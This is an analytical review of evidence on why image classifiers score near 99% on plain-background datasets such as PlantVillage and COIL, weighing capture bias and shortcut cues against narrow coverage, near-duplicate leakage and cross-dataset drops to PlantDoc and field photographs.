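Erukude and colleagues expect the wavelet transform and the median filter to weaken the visible content but preserve or even strengthen traces of the session. If accuracy stays the same or rises after either is applied, they suspect capture bias.

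| Collection | Uniform guessing | Unaltered | Tiles of 1 pixel | Tiles of 16 | Tiles of 32 | Fourier | Wavelet (Haar) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10% | 59% | 10% | 28.4% | 30.3% | 38% | 50% | 55% |
| Natural Images | 14.3% | 85% | 40.5% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 72.8% | 81.7% |
| CT scans | 25% | 70% | 38% | 44% | 42% | 54% | 69% | 69% |
| COIL-20 | 5% | 100% | 20% | 13% | 10% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
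| Yale Faces | 6.7% | 70% | 18.8% | 9% | 13.3% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Caltech 20 | 5% | 36.6% | 11.6% | 14.1% | 8.1% | 30% | 35% | 39% |

Erukude takes the scores on scrambled pictures as a sign that nearly all of these collections contain some bias. But shuffling single pixels leaves their colours unchanged. A photograph of an aeroplane is still mostly blue, and a large pale object in COIL-20 still produces more bright pixels than a small dark one. Shuffling larger tiles also preserves some texture, which may be why the Imagenette score rises from 10% to about 30%. The highest score on shuffled pixels, 40.5%, was for Natural Images, whose pictures came from many sources and are unlikely to share a capture session. The scores on scrambled pictures therefore seem to reflect ordinary colour and texture at least as much as capture bias.

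His result for the blank corners of COIL-20 images, 27.8% against 5% for guessing, has a similar problem. The makers of COIL-20 discarded the background and cropped each picture tightly around the object, so a corner is either black or part of the object. A box may reach a corner that a round bowl would leave black, so the corner can give some information about the object's shape.

The Fourier transform lowered accuracy on all six collections, and Erukude and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help to detect bias. They are more positive about wavelets, which, as they predicted, lowered accuracy on Imagenette and Natural Images but not on COIL-20 or Yale Faces. The evidence for this pattern is weak. Accuracy on COIL-20 was already 100% and could not rise, and accuracy on an easy collection might stay that high after any transform that leaves its objects distinguishable. The ten-point rise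 on Yale Faces is nine of 90 test pictures, which is about the margin of error. None of the six was a controlled collection known to be free of capture bias, so the experiment can't show whether wavelets detect bias or merely affect uniform pictures less. Erukude and colleagues also warn that a collection may pass their test and still be biased in some other way.

### Whether a classifier uses the cue

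All the experiments so far train a new classifier on damaged or partial pictures. A classifier that receives only a blank corner has to use whatever is there, but one trained on whole leaves also has spots, veins and outlines to go by, and it might ignore the paper behind them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore distinguish a shortcut opportunity, which is a property of the data, from the rule a network actually learns. A defender of high scores could accept that a classifier given only eight border pixels predicts 49% of PlantVillage's labels correctly, and still argue that a classifier with 99% accuracy on whole images recognises diseases.

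Some evidence suggests that networks favour cues that are easy to extract, even when another cue predicts the label better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated artificial data with two cues and varied how reliable each was and how easy it was to extract. In one experiment, the intended cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the other agreed only 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the stronger cue more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones. A standard image network trained on coloured shapes also relied more on the colour of a large circle than on that of a small square, even when the square's colour was the better predictor. Hermann and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, this bias is absent with linear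 units but appears with the nonlinear units that practical networks use.

A plain background sheet covers much of a PlantVillage picture, and its colour is easy to extract, so a network could plausibly learn to use that colour even though the leaf predicts the label better. Researchers have to test classifiers trained on whole leaves to find out whether networks do this.

Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, trained four convolutional networks on full pictures from each of eight plant datasets. They then tested the networks, without further training, on patches of 20 by 20 pixels from the corners and the centre, enlarged to the networks' input size. On a version of PlantVillage with 15 classes, average accuracy fell from 87.5% on full pictures to 12.9% on patches. They compare the 12.9% with 6.7% for uniform guessing and report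 a moderate bias.

The largest-class rate also changes this conclusion. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) lists 3,209 pictures of tomato yellow leaf curl virus among the 20,638 in the 15-class version. A program that always answered with this disease would be right 15.5% of the time, more often than the networks were on average. Accuracy for individual combinations of network and patch position ranged from 9.1% to 19.1%, so a few exceeded that rate, but the centre patches may show part of the leaf.

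Results on DeepWeeds, a collection of weed photographs from northern Australia, show how much the choice of baseline can matter. The networks classified 51.7% of its patches correctly, against 11.1% for uniform guessing. When Dalal and colleagues retested them on equal numbers of pictures from each class, accuracy dropped to about the level of chance. The networks had probably been assigning nearly every patch to the same common class. On OpenSprayer, a two-class weed collection, accuracy on patches was about 70% and mostly held up under the same check, so the method can find background cues that a trained network responds to. Dalal and colleagues ran the check only on the four datasets with the largest apparent bias, which did not include PlantVillage.

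A low score on patches doesn't prove that a network ignores the background. An enlarged patch of blank paper is unlike the training images. A network might use the colour of the sheet only to decide between two diseases that look alike, in which case the colour wouldn't help when there is no leaf. The networks in this study also scored well below 99% on full pictures, so they may not behave like the classifiers with the highest scores.

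Molhi and colleagues kept the pictures at full size and blanked out either the background or the leaf. Their classifier scored 98.97% on the original pictures, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. The background score is above the 15.5% floor, but blanking out the leaf left a hole with the leaf's outline. Their program also found the leaf by its colour, so some brown or yellow tissue, which is often the diseased part, may have stayed in the "background".

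More importantly, they had trained this classifier to disregard backgrounds. In the last stage of training, a third of the pictures were originals, a third showed the leaf on a black background, and a third showed it on random noise. An earlier version with ordinary training scored 99.13% on the originals, but they report leaf-only and background-only tests just for the later version. Their results show that a network can classify PlantVillage almost perfectly with little help from the background, but not that networks normally do.

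They also summarise the results in a single coefficient, the drop from original to background-only accuracy divided by original accuracy. It comes to 0.762, which they interpret as about 76% of the classifier's predictive ability coming from the leaf. But accuracy can't be divided between leaf and background in this way, because the two carry overlapping information. The classifier kept 98% of its original accuracy with the leaf alone and 24% with the background alone, which adds up to 122%.

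Mohanty and colleagues also obtained high accuracy on segmented leaves, with the background removed. This does not rule out capture bias, because the leaf pixels still come from the same session, with the same light and focus.

Looking inside a trained classifier gives more direct evidence that networks use the background. *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024) applies a method that cuts pictures into segments, groups similar ones, and estimates how strongly each group pushes the network towards a class. Background colour was one of the influences. Pictures of apple scab tended to have a uniform light purple background, and pictures of spider mite damage on tomatoes a darker, grey-brown one. The network had also learned about disease, since for black rot, segments with spots had more influence than healthy parts of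 the leaf. It seems to have used both kinds of cue, but the method doesn't measure how many correct answers would have been wrong without the background.

Collecting the pictures differently would be a more decisive test. Model and Shamir recommend photographing the classes in random order, so that no class has its own session, or taking the training and test pictures in separate sessions. With separate sessions, a classifier that relied on the light in the training pictures would lose accuracy on the test pictures, while one that recognised the disease should not. To split PlantVillage this way, a developer would need to know which pictures came from which session. If each class had only one session, no split would be enough, and somebody would have to photograph more leaves.

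## The view that the score is sound but covers too few conditions

A classifier that scores 99% on plain pictures may well have learned what a diseased leaf looks like. Hilal and colleagues, and others who worry about coverage, can accept this and still doubt that the score predicts performance in practice, because pose, size, light and clutter hardly vary in such tests. A classifier that detects rust on a leaf laid out on a sheet can still miss it on one that is half in shadow, far from the camera and partly hidden by its neighbours, and a test without such leaves can't reveal this.

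Test images can differ greatly from those a classifier is meant to handle. In *Fruit recognition from images using deep learning*, Mureşan and Oltean (2017) hoped to build a robot that would check shop aisles for misplaced goods and understocked shelves. They removed the backgrounds from their Fruits-360 pictures because they feared that a classifier trained with noisy backgrounds would fail when the background changed. But shops display fruit in piles, and the main collection shows each fruit alone on white. Oltean now offers a separate set of 457 pictures with several objects in each.

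### Objects that hardly vary within a class

In 2006 the usual test for programs that recognise many kinds of object was Caltech 101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (Ponce, Berg and colleagues, 2006) includes a simple check of how much the collection's pictures vary. Antonio Torralba, a co-author, resized all the pictures in a class to 150 by 128 pixels and averaged the colours at each point. A person could still easily recognise many of the classes from these averages, because most objects were centred, in a typical pose, with little or no clutter. If the objects had varied widely in position and pose, each average would have been a roughly even blur.

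Ponce and colleagues see two problems with such pictures. A program that compares whole pictures and can't tolerate changes in size or rotation may score well on them but fail elsewhere. A more sophisticated program that does tolerate such changes gains no advantage on these pictures, so the test can't show that it is better.

They extend the warning to COIL-100 and to CogVis, another dataset with simple backgrounds, based on experiments by Jianguo Zhang and colleagues. Zhang's team used pictures from the 2005 PASCAL challenge, which asked programs to find motorbikes, bicycles, cars and people in realistic scenes. Their program described each picture as a collection of small local features. Because annotators had marked where the objects were, the team could separate the object features from the background features and replace the background features. In one version, they shuffled the backgrounds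 among all the pictures, so that a face might get the background of a car. In another, they took every background from a fixed camera's view of one natural scene.

Training and testing on objects alone gave the best results, and using the fixed scene for both gave results almost as good. When tested on the original pictures, however, programs trained on objects alone or on the fixed scene did worse than those trained on original or shuffled backgrounds. Ponce and colleagues think training on the clean pictures caused overfitting. A program trained on the original pictures also did drastically worse when the test backgrounds were harder than the training ones.

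Ponce and colleagues conclude from this that high scores on COIL-100, CogVis and to some extent Caltech 101 do not necessarily carry over to real images with varying backgrounds. The evidence is indirect, since nobody ran these experiments on COIL-100 or CogVis. They give detailed curves only for the "people" category, though they report similar results for the others. The program used hand-designed features, whereas modern networks learn their own. Still, in these experiments, good results on isolated objects were a poor guide to results on the same objects in their surroundings.

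### A simple model that matched the leading systems

In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) tested Caltech 101 by running a program on it that should do badly. They based the program on V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Neuroscientists would not expect a model of V1 alone to recognise objects, because it has no mechanism for tolerating changes in position, size or pose.

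The program turns a picture grey and passes 96 filters over it, one for each combination of six stripe widths and 16 stripe angles. It limits the filters' responses to between 0 and 1, scales them relative to their neighbours, and shrinks the map from each filter to 30 by 30 points, which leaves 86,400 numbers per picture. Pinto and colleagues compressed these numbers further and trained a simple linear classifier on them.

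The program classified 61% of Caltech 101 correctly with 15 training pictures per class, and 67% with 30. Guessing would get less than 1%, and the five leading systems Pinto and colleagues compared it with did about as well or worse. A linear classifier working on the raw pixels scored only 16% and 17%, so the filters helped. To check their procedure, Pinto and colleagues scrambled the labels and confirmed that accuracy fell to chance.

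Either the researchers had stumbled on an overlooked model of object recognition, or the test was too easy in some way. To find out, they built a test that seems much easier, with only two categories, cars and planes, and a handful of objects in each. They rendered the pictures from three-dimensional computer models, which let them control how much each object's position, size and rotation could vary. As they allowed more variation, the program's accuracy fell rapidly and eventually reached 50%, the level expected from guessing.

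When Pinto and colleagues increased the number of training pictures from 100 per category to 1,530, the program's performance at the fourth level of variation rose by only 2.7%. Lack of training therefore doesn't explain the failure. The training pictures contained the variation, but the program couldn't make use of them.

Pinto and colleagues also note that the backgrounds in Caltech 101 correlate strongly with the classes. Some of the 67% may therefore come from recognizing backgrounds such as streets and skies, which would support the shortcut view as much as the coverage view. The car and plane images are better evidence for the coverage view because the experimenters chose the backgrounds and deliberately varied the objects. Object position and size vary even less in many near-uniform datasets than in Caltech 101, so a high score on them gives little reason to think that a program tolerates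 changes in either.

### One kind of variation or several at once

Deep networks cope with such changes much better than a model of V1, but a test that varies one thing at a time can still overstate their ability. For *Humans and deep networks largely agree...* (2016), Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues rendered cars, ships, motorcycles and animals from about 16 computer models each and placed them on natural scenes. They took two networks already trained on ImageNet, one with 8 layers and one with 19, and used 300 pictures per category to train a linear classifier on the networks' output.

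When only one factor varied, both networks scored about 100%, even at the highest level of variation. At that level, an object's size or position could change by up to 60%, or the object could turn by up to 90 degrees. When three factors varied together, accuracy fell at the two higher levels. At the highest level, accuracy was best when the fixed factor was rotation in depth, which turns a different side of the object towards the camera.

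This result is directly relevant to COIL, where only pose varies much. A network could score close to 100% on COIL and still lose accuracy on the same objects if their size and position also changed. COIL does at least vary pose, the factor that Kheradpisheh and colleagues found hardest.

Their experiments with people suggest that clutter also makes the other changes harder to handle. Volunteers saw each picture for a fortieth of a second. On plain backgrounds, they named the category correctly more than 90% of the time, even at the highest level of variation. On natural backgrounds, accuracy dropped substantially as variation increased, and at the highest level it was about 20 percentage points higher when the objects were not rotated in depth. A test on plain backgrounds can therefore understate how much harder rotation makes recognition.

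The networks' scores may be somewhat inflated. Kheradpisheh and colleagues drew training and test pictures at random from the same pool, and with so few computer models per category, the networks must have been trained on nearly all the test objects in other poses. The same problem can arise with real photographs when pictures of one object end up in both the training and test sets.

### When a test picture has a twin in the training set

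A near-duplicate is a picture so similar to another that having one in training makes the other easy. COIL is full of them. Each object has 72 views, 5 degrees apart, so every view has two neighbours. Suppose a developer picks 12 views at random for the test and trains on the other 60, as Model and Shamir did. For a given test view, the chance that one particular neighbour is also in the test set is 11 in 71, and if it is, the chance that the other neighbour is there too is 10 in 70. So:

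share of test views with a training view 5 degrees away = 1 − (11 × 10) ÷ (71 × 70) ≈ 98%

In COIL-100, that leaves only about 27 of the 1,200 test views without such a neighbour. A nearest-neighbour method, like the one on the early MNIST leaderboard, would succeed whenever turning an object by 5 degrees changes the picture less than swapping it for a different object. The program would match the surface of the cup itself, so it would not need any trace of the lighting or the camera. It also would not need any information about how cups look from other angles.

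Holding out more views at random makes little difference. Even if half the views are in the test set, 76% of those test views still have a training view 5 degrees away. Holding out 12 consecutive views works better, because only the two at the ends have a training view that close, and the two in the middle are 30 degrees from the nearest training view.

Whether the same cup may appear in both the training and test sets depends on the task. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of 128 collections of time series, distinguishes two tasks that need different splits. A program meant to recognise a class in new subjects must be tested on subjects absent from the training set, while one meant to recognise known subjects must be tested on new recordings of them. COIL sets the second task, since each object is its own class, but 12 views picked from a single turn of the turntable hardly count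 as a new recording.

ImageNet has far fewer exact copies. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that 797 of its 50,000 validation pictures, or 1.6%, also appear in the training set. This figure counts only pictures that match pixel for pixel, so it isn't directly comparable with COIL's 98%. The paper also reports many looser matches from the same photo shoot or scene.

Fruits-360 consists of film frames, which can be even closer together than COIL's views. In the version that Mureşan and Oltean describe, many classes have 656 pictures (492 for training and 164 for testing), and others have 984 or 1,312. These totals are all multiples of 328, so filming one full turn probably produced about 328 frames, one for every 1.1 degrees. Mureşan and Oltean don't say how they divided the frames. If they chose a quarter of them at random for testing, about 94% of test frames would have a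 training frame 1.1 degrees away (1 − ¼ × ¼). If they set aside one unbroken quarter of each turn, the frames in the middle of that quarter would be about 45 degrees from the nearest training frame.

Their results suggest that not every test frame had such a close match in the training set. Their best network got 99.86% of the training pictures right but only 97.04% of the test pictures, and it would rarely misclassify a frame one degree away from one it has learned. But 164 pictures are only half a film, so in most classes the test set probably shows the same individual fruit as the training set. In April 2025 Oltean released a version that avoids this by putting different varieties in the test and training folders. It has only three classes, apples, cherries and tomatoes.

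*Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* (2020) re-examines a method that sorts videos into quality classes. The method's developers had let frames from the same video into both the training and validation sets, which made the validation score useless as a check. Networks trained with a correct split reached 46.5% on the test set, compared with 41.1% for always choosing the most common class.

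In PlantVillage, the number of test pictures that share a leaf with a training picture depends on how many pictures the photographers took of each leaf as they turned it. If a developer puts a random 80% of the pictures in the training set, a test picture of a leaf photographed k times has a chance of about 1 − 0.2^(k − 1) of sharing that leaf with at least one training picture. The chance is 80% for two pictures and more than 99% for four. The turned leaf has the same spots, holes and veins, so a network could recognise the leaf instead of the disease.

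Near-duplicates therefore complicate the claim that such a score is sound. The score may be a fair estimate for more pictures of the same leaves, but it can be too high for new leaves, even with the same camera and sheet. Keeping all the pictures of each leaf together, in either the training set or the test set, avoids this.

How much near-duplicates inflate a score varies from one dataset to another. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) finds that networks memorise near-identical pictures as well as identical ones, and that both are common across the splits of visual datasets. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) measures the effect on classifiers that identify malicious software from pictures made from its code. On three datasets, accuracy on test pictures with a near-duplicate in the training set differed from accuracy on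 the rest by 16, 22 and 2 percentage points. Counting a dataset's near-duplicates is therefore not enough to tell how much they inflate its scores.

### Maize leaves from outside PlantVillage

*Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (Asif, Asif and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to predict harvests from a table of 414 rows. On a random split, it explained 99.4% of the variation in yield. The researchers then noticed that the table contained only 46 separate observations, each copied nine times. When they held out whole years, so that no copy of a test row remained in training, the same program did worse than always predicting the average.

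Their project also included a network that sorts photographs of maize leaves into healthy and diseased. They trained it on 3,080 PlantVillage pictures and tested it on 772 others, and it classified 771 of those correctly (99.87%). They call this figure optimistic, partly because some leaves appear more than once in PlantVillage and partly because they had used the same 772 pictures to decide when to stop training.

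For a harder test, Asif and colleagues used a public collection of 4,188 maize-leaf pictures. They computed a 64-bit fingerprint of each picture and compared it with the fingerprints of PlantVillage's maize pictures. Resizing or slightly altering an image changes its fingerprint little. The fingerprints of 3,852 pictures matched exactly. The other 336 differed from every PlantVillage picture by at least 12 bits, so Asif and colleagues treated them as unseen. The network recognised 324 of these as diseased, or 96.4% (95% confidence interval 93.9% to 97.9%). It made no mistakes on a sample of 800 copies. If they had tested on the whole collection, including the copies, they would have reported about 99.7%.

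The 96.4% is not an accuracy in the same sense as the 99.87%, because all 336 leaves were diseased. It is the network's recall for diseased leaves, and a program that called every picture diseased would score 100% on it. Accuracy also depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of healthy leaves that the network calls diseased:

accuracy = (share diseased × recall) + (share healthy × (1 − false-alarm rate))

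In a field where one leaf in ten is diseased, a recall of 96.4% would give an accuracy of 97.8% if the false-alarm rate were 2%, but only about 55% if it were 50%. Asif and colleagues could not measure the false-alarm rate outside PlantVillage, because every picture of a healthy leaf in the larger collection came from PlantVillage. A fairer comparison is with the network's recall on its original test, where it found all 539 diseased leaves, so recall fell from 100% to 96.4%.

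Nobody has established how the 336 pictures were taken. The collection's description gives its sources as PlantVillage and PlantDoc, a set of plant photographs gathered from the internet. Asif and colleagues presume that whatever did not come from PlantVillage came from PlantDoc, but they did not check each picture. The result is therefore evidence about another source of images, not about any particular field, camera or kind of light. None of the pictures came from Bahawalpur, the part of Punjab where Asif and colleagues want to test the classifier next.

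The result fits the coverage view fairly well, since a network that had learned nothing about disease would probably not find 96% of the diseased leaves in unfamiliar pictures. Such a network might, though, if it tended to label anything unfamiliar as diseased. Asif and colleagues gave theirs one picture of random noise, which it labelled healthy with a probability of 0.535, but one picture is very weak evidence. Testing the network on a few hundred healthy leaves from the same source would settle whether it has this tendency.

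### What the view predicts about wider data

Both this view and the shortcut view imply that a classifier that scores 99% on plain pictures may do badly on a grower's photographs, but they differ over the remedy. If the classifier has learned to recognise the disease but has only seen it in one pose and one light, then training it on pictures with more varied poses, lighting and clutter should fix the problem. Ponce and colleagues similarly recommend training on the most difficult dataset available when the test pictures will differ from the training pictures, because varied backgrounds make the classifier more robust.

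On this view, the data should cover more conditions, and another thousand pictures of leaves on the same grey sheet would add almost nothing. The program must also be able to learn from the variety, which Pinto and colleagues' model of V1 could not. Even Kheradpisheh and colleagues' networks lost accuracy when several factors varied strongly, although their training pictures varied in the same way. The networks might have done better with more than 300 pictures per category, or if the experimenters had retrained the whole network instead of only the final classifier.

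On the shortcut view, wider data helps only if it also removes the capture bias. Oltean recalls filming the first fruits in a room with blue walls, and their reflection is visible in many of the early pictures. Filming more varieties there, one at a time, would add new shapes and colours, but each film would still have its own light. A developer could add thousands of field photographs with every kind of weather and clutter, but if the photographs of each disease came from a different farm, a classifier could learn to recognise the farms.

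The background experiments that Ponce and colleagues describe can't show which of the two views is right, because shuffling the backgrounds made them more varied within each class and also broke their link with the class. A developer could separate these effects with two new training sets of equal size. For one, photographers would work in fields and vary the light, distance and clutter, but photograph each disease at a different farm. For the other, they would keep the plain sheet and the fixed lamp but photograph the diseases in random order. On growers' photographs from new farms, the classifier trained on the field set should do better than the other if narrow coverage is the main problem, and worse if capture bias is.

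## What happens to the same classifiers on photographs from elsewhere

The shortcut and coverage views both imply that a classifier trained on plain pictures will lose accuracy elsewhere. Developers can check this with a cross-dataset test, in which they train the classifier on one collection and test it on another with the same classes. Plant researchers have run several such tests on classifiers trained on PlantVillage and found large drops in accuracy. The cause of a drop is harder to identify, because two collections usually differ in several ways at once.

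### Sixty configurations and 240 online photographs

Mohanty and colleagues wanted to know whether a network learns what plant diseases look like or only picks up the biases of PlantVillage. They trained networks in 60 configurations, combining two designs (AlexNet and GoogLeNet), two starting points (random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet), three versions of the pictures (colour, grey and segmented) and five ways of dividing the data into training and test sets. To keep near-duplicates out of the test set, they put all pictures of the same leaf on one side of the split, but they could only do this for the 41,112 of 54,306 pictures whose leaf they could identify. The remaining quarter could still include leaves that appeared on both sides.

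The best network, a GoogLeNet that started from ImageNet weights, got 99.35% of its test pictures right. To compare configurations, Mohanty and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the network's answers for a class that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For this design, the average F1 was 99.34% on colour pictures, 99.25% on segmented leaves and 98.00% on grey pictures, so removing the background lowered it by less than a tenth of a point. The program that removed the backgrounds also corrected colour casts, which were very strong in parts of PlantVillage. A network can evidently score over 99% without the sheet or an overall tint, although the one trained on colour pictures may still have used both.

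Mohanty and colleagues then collected photographs from Bing's image search and from IPM Images, an online library of pest and disease pictures. They checked the pictures by eye and ended up with one set of 121 and another of 119. The best network on the first set classified 31.4% of the pictures correctly, and the best on the second classified 31.7% correctly. Because the sets are so small, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. A different configuration did best on each set, which suggests that they chose the networks by their scores on these same pictures. If so, both figures slightly overstate the networks' accuracy, because the highest of many scores is partly luck.

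On the first set, the best network was one trained on segmented leaves. It had never seen PlantVillage's background sheets, so it can't have learned to rely on them, yet it still got more than two thirds of the pictures wrong. The sheets therefore can't be the whole explanation. But Mohanty and colleagues don't state whether they also cut the leaves out of the online photographs. If they didn't, some of the errors would come from soil and stems, which the network had never seen in training.

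Some of what their networks had learned about disease did carry over. The correct label was among the network's five most confident answers for 52.9% of the first set and 65.6% of the second. Mohanty and colleagues also tried giving the network the name of the crop, since a grower would know it. For the nine crops in the first set with at least two classes each, the network then chose correctly 47.8% of the time, compared with 22.5% for guessing.

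### PlantDoc

Later researchers have mostly tested on PlantDoc, which is larger. To make it, Singh, Jain and colleagues (2019) searched Google Images and Ecosia for the names of PlantVillage's 38 classes and downloaded about 20,900 pictures. Four people sorted these, using information from the source websites and guidelines from the American Phytopathological Society. They removed laboratory photographs, duplicates and pictures without leaves, and two people checked every picture. Dropping the classes with fewer than 50 pictures left 2,598 pictures in 27 classes.

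In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) trained three networks on PlantVillage and tested them on 252 PlantDoc pictures. Two were standard networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, that had already been trained on ImageNet. The third, also called TinyCNN, was their own design for cheap phones. It has only 193,190 parameters and started from random weights.

| Network | PlantVillage | PlantDoc, strict | PlantDoc, restricted |
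|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 99.77% | 28.57% | 31.35% |
| ResNet18 | 99.67% | 26.98% | 30.16% |
| TinyCNN | 98.88% | 13.10% | 17.06% |

Under strict scoring, the network may answer with any of PlantVillage's 38 classes, although only 27 have a counterpart in PlantDoc. Labeling a potato leaf as an orange leaf with huanglongbing counts as an error, as it would in use. Under restricted scoring, Ho-Lam and Nguyen ignored the network's scores for the other 11 classes and took the highest of the rest. This can only turn wrong answers into right ones, and for MobileNetV2 it raised the number correct from 72 to just 79. Answers outside PlantDoc's classes therefore explain very little of the drop.

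On PlantDoc, the 95% interval for strict accuracy is 23.3% to 34.4% for MobileNetV2 and 9.5% to 17.8% for TinyCNN, a clear difference between two networks that were less than a point apart on PlantVillage. TinyCNN was both the smallest network and the only one without ImageNet training, so either could explain its larger drop in accuracy. All three networks did better than always guessing the largest class, which would score 6.0%. That class, tomato yellow leaf curl virus, has 15 of the 252 pictures in PlantDoc's test set, according to *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues, 2026).

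### Heat maps and the off-leaf ratio

Ho-Lam and Nguyen looked for the cause of the drop with Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map of the regions that pushed a network towards its answer. A convolutional network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, each of which records where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score of the chosen class would rise if the values in a grid rose slightly, and uses the average over the grid as that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the picture:

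heat at a position = max(0, sum over all grids of weight × value at that position)

From this they calculated an off-leaf ratio:

off-leaf ratio = heat outside the leaf ÷ heat in the whole picture

The ratio was above 80% in every PlantDoc picture that Ho-Lam and Nguyen show. Some of these pictures were of healthy leaves that the network had labelled correctly, so even a correct answer may have depended little on the leaf. They conclude that the networks had partly learned to recognise PlantVillage's photographic conditions instead of disease symptoms. That would fit Noyan's finding that eight border pixels predict about half of PlantVillage's labels.

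The heat maps are fairly weak evidence for this conclusion. Ho-Lam and Nguyen show only a few pictures and trained each network from a single random seed. They call the off-leaf ratio a qualitative diagnostic because it depends on how accurately a mask marks the leaf. How to interpret the ratio also depends on the size of the leaf. If a leaf fills a fifth of the frame, heat spread evenly over the picture already gives a ratio of 80%, but the same ratio would be striking for a leaf that fills most of the frame. The maps are also coarse, since the last grid in MobileNetV2 and ResNet18 has only 7 by 7 cells, so heat from a spot near the edge of a leaf spills onto the background.

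More importantly, the maps come from PlantDoc, where the networks usually failed. A network that has learned to recognise rust as orange spots on a flat, evenly lit leaf may find no match on a leaf in shadow and respond to something in the background instead. Its heat map would then look much like that of a network that had never learned about rust. Maps of PlantVillage pictures would be better evidence of what a network used to reach 99.77%. Singh and colleagues published maps for two diseased leaves, one with corn leaf blight and one with tomato bacterial spot, and both highlighted the damaged areas. Neither team shows enough pictures to tell which pattern is typical.

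### How much harder the new pictures are

PlantDoc might be difficult for any classifier, even one trained on similar pictures. A developer can find out how difficult it is by training a second classifier on PlantDoc and testing it there.

Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, did this with a ResNet-18. They trained it on either PlantVillage or PlantDoc, tested it on held-out pictures from both, and report macro-F1, the average F1 over all classes. The network trained on PlantVillage scored 98.9% on PlantVillage and 11.5% on PlantDoc. The one trained on PlantDoc scored only 57.4% on PlantDoc. The drop of 87.4 points therefore has two parts:

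98.9 − 11.5 = (98.9 − 57.4) + (57.4 − 11.5) = 41.5 + 45.9

The first part, 41.5 points, is the difference between the two networks' scores when each is tested on its own collection. The second, 45.9 points, is the accuracy lost on PlantDoc by training on PlantVillage instead. Any effect of shortcuts or narrow coverage on the network's PlantDoc score is in the second part, so attributing all 87 points to plain backgrounds would overstate their effect by almost half of the total.

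Accuracy figures also support this. Sapkota and colleagues trained two other networks on PlantDoc, and these classified 59.1% and 63.9% of the 252 test pictures correctly. The accuracy of Ho-Lam and Nguyen's MobileNetV2 fell 71 percentage points from PlantVillage to PlantDoc. If it had matched the better of these two networks on PlantDoc, the drop would have been about half as large.

The division is rough. PlantDoc has about 2,000 training pictures and PlantVillage more than 40,000, so a larger PlantDoc would probably raise the 57.4% and move some points from the first part to the second. The choice of network also matters. When Singh and colleagues shrank their pictures to 100 by 100 pixels and used VGG16, the network got 13.7% right after training on PlantDoc and 15.1% after training on PlantVillage. Training on PlantDoc was no better in this set-up, so the 15.1% can't simply be blamed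 on PlantVillage.

Singh and colleagues also cropped 9,216 single leaves out of their photographs. Their best network scored 39.9% on these after training on PlantVillage and 49.0% after training on other cropped leaves. The second score may be too high. OpenML's *Meta-Album Plant Doc Dataset (Mini)* notes that several cropped leaves can come from the same photograph, so if Singh and colleagues split the leaves at random, some test leaves came from the same photographs as training leaves.

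Two other studies used fewer classes. *Evaluating Impacts between Laboratory and Field-Collected Datasets for Plant Disease Classification* (Fenu and Malloci, 2022) compared healthy apple leaves with leaves with scab or cedar rust. It used equal numbers from each class, 630 from PlantVillage and 516 from a field collection, and trained a separate network on each collection. *An Empirical Study on Machine Learning Models for Potato Leaf Disease Classification* (Ghosh, Rameshan and Dileep, 2021) compared PlantVillage's potato leaves with 3,387 photographs from the fields of India's Central Potato Research Institute. Both sets contain healthy leaves, early blight and late blight.

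| Study and measure | Plain to plain | Plain to other | Other to other | Other to plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nalwanga and colleagues, many crops, macro-F1 | 98.9% | 11.5% | 57.4% | 31.9% |
| Singh and colleagues, cropped leaves, accuracy | – | 39.9% | 49.0% | – |
| Ghosh and colleagues, potato, accuracy | 98.6% | 53.7% | 88.9% | 44.2% |
| Fenu and Malloci, apple, accuracy | 99.4% | – | 87.3% | – |

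("Plain to other" means training on PlantVillage and testing on the other collection.)

Networks trained on field photographs to distinguish only three classes got nearly nine in ten right, so the field pictures were not hopelessly difficult. For potato, training on field pictures reduces the 45-point drop in accuracy to about 10 points.

A high score on images from the field can also be misleading. Sapkota and colleagues trained networks to tell three tomato diseases apart in video frames from a field robot, and the networks scored 96.8% to 99.8%. But all the late blight frames came from one field and all the frames of the other two diseases came from another, so a network could separate late blight from the others by recognising the field.

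### Other causes and how to isolate them

The part of the drop that comes from training on PlantVillage is probably due mainly to shortcuts and unfamiliar conditions. A developer can test for background shortcuts by keeping the leaf and changing what is behind it. Ghosh and colleagues did something close to this when they cut the leaves out of their field photographs with a program that kept most of the leaf area and some background. Their best potato network trained on PlantVillage had labelled 283 of the 335 original field test pictures as early blight. On the cut-out versions, it labelled 138 as early blight and the rest as late blight. At least 145 answers changed although the leaves were the same, so the backgrounds affected them.

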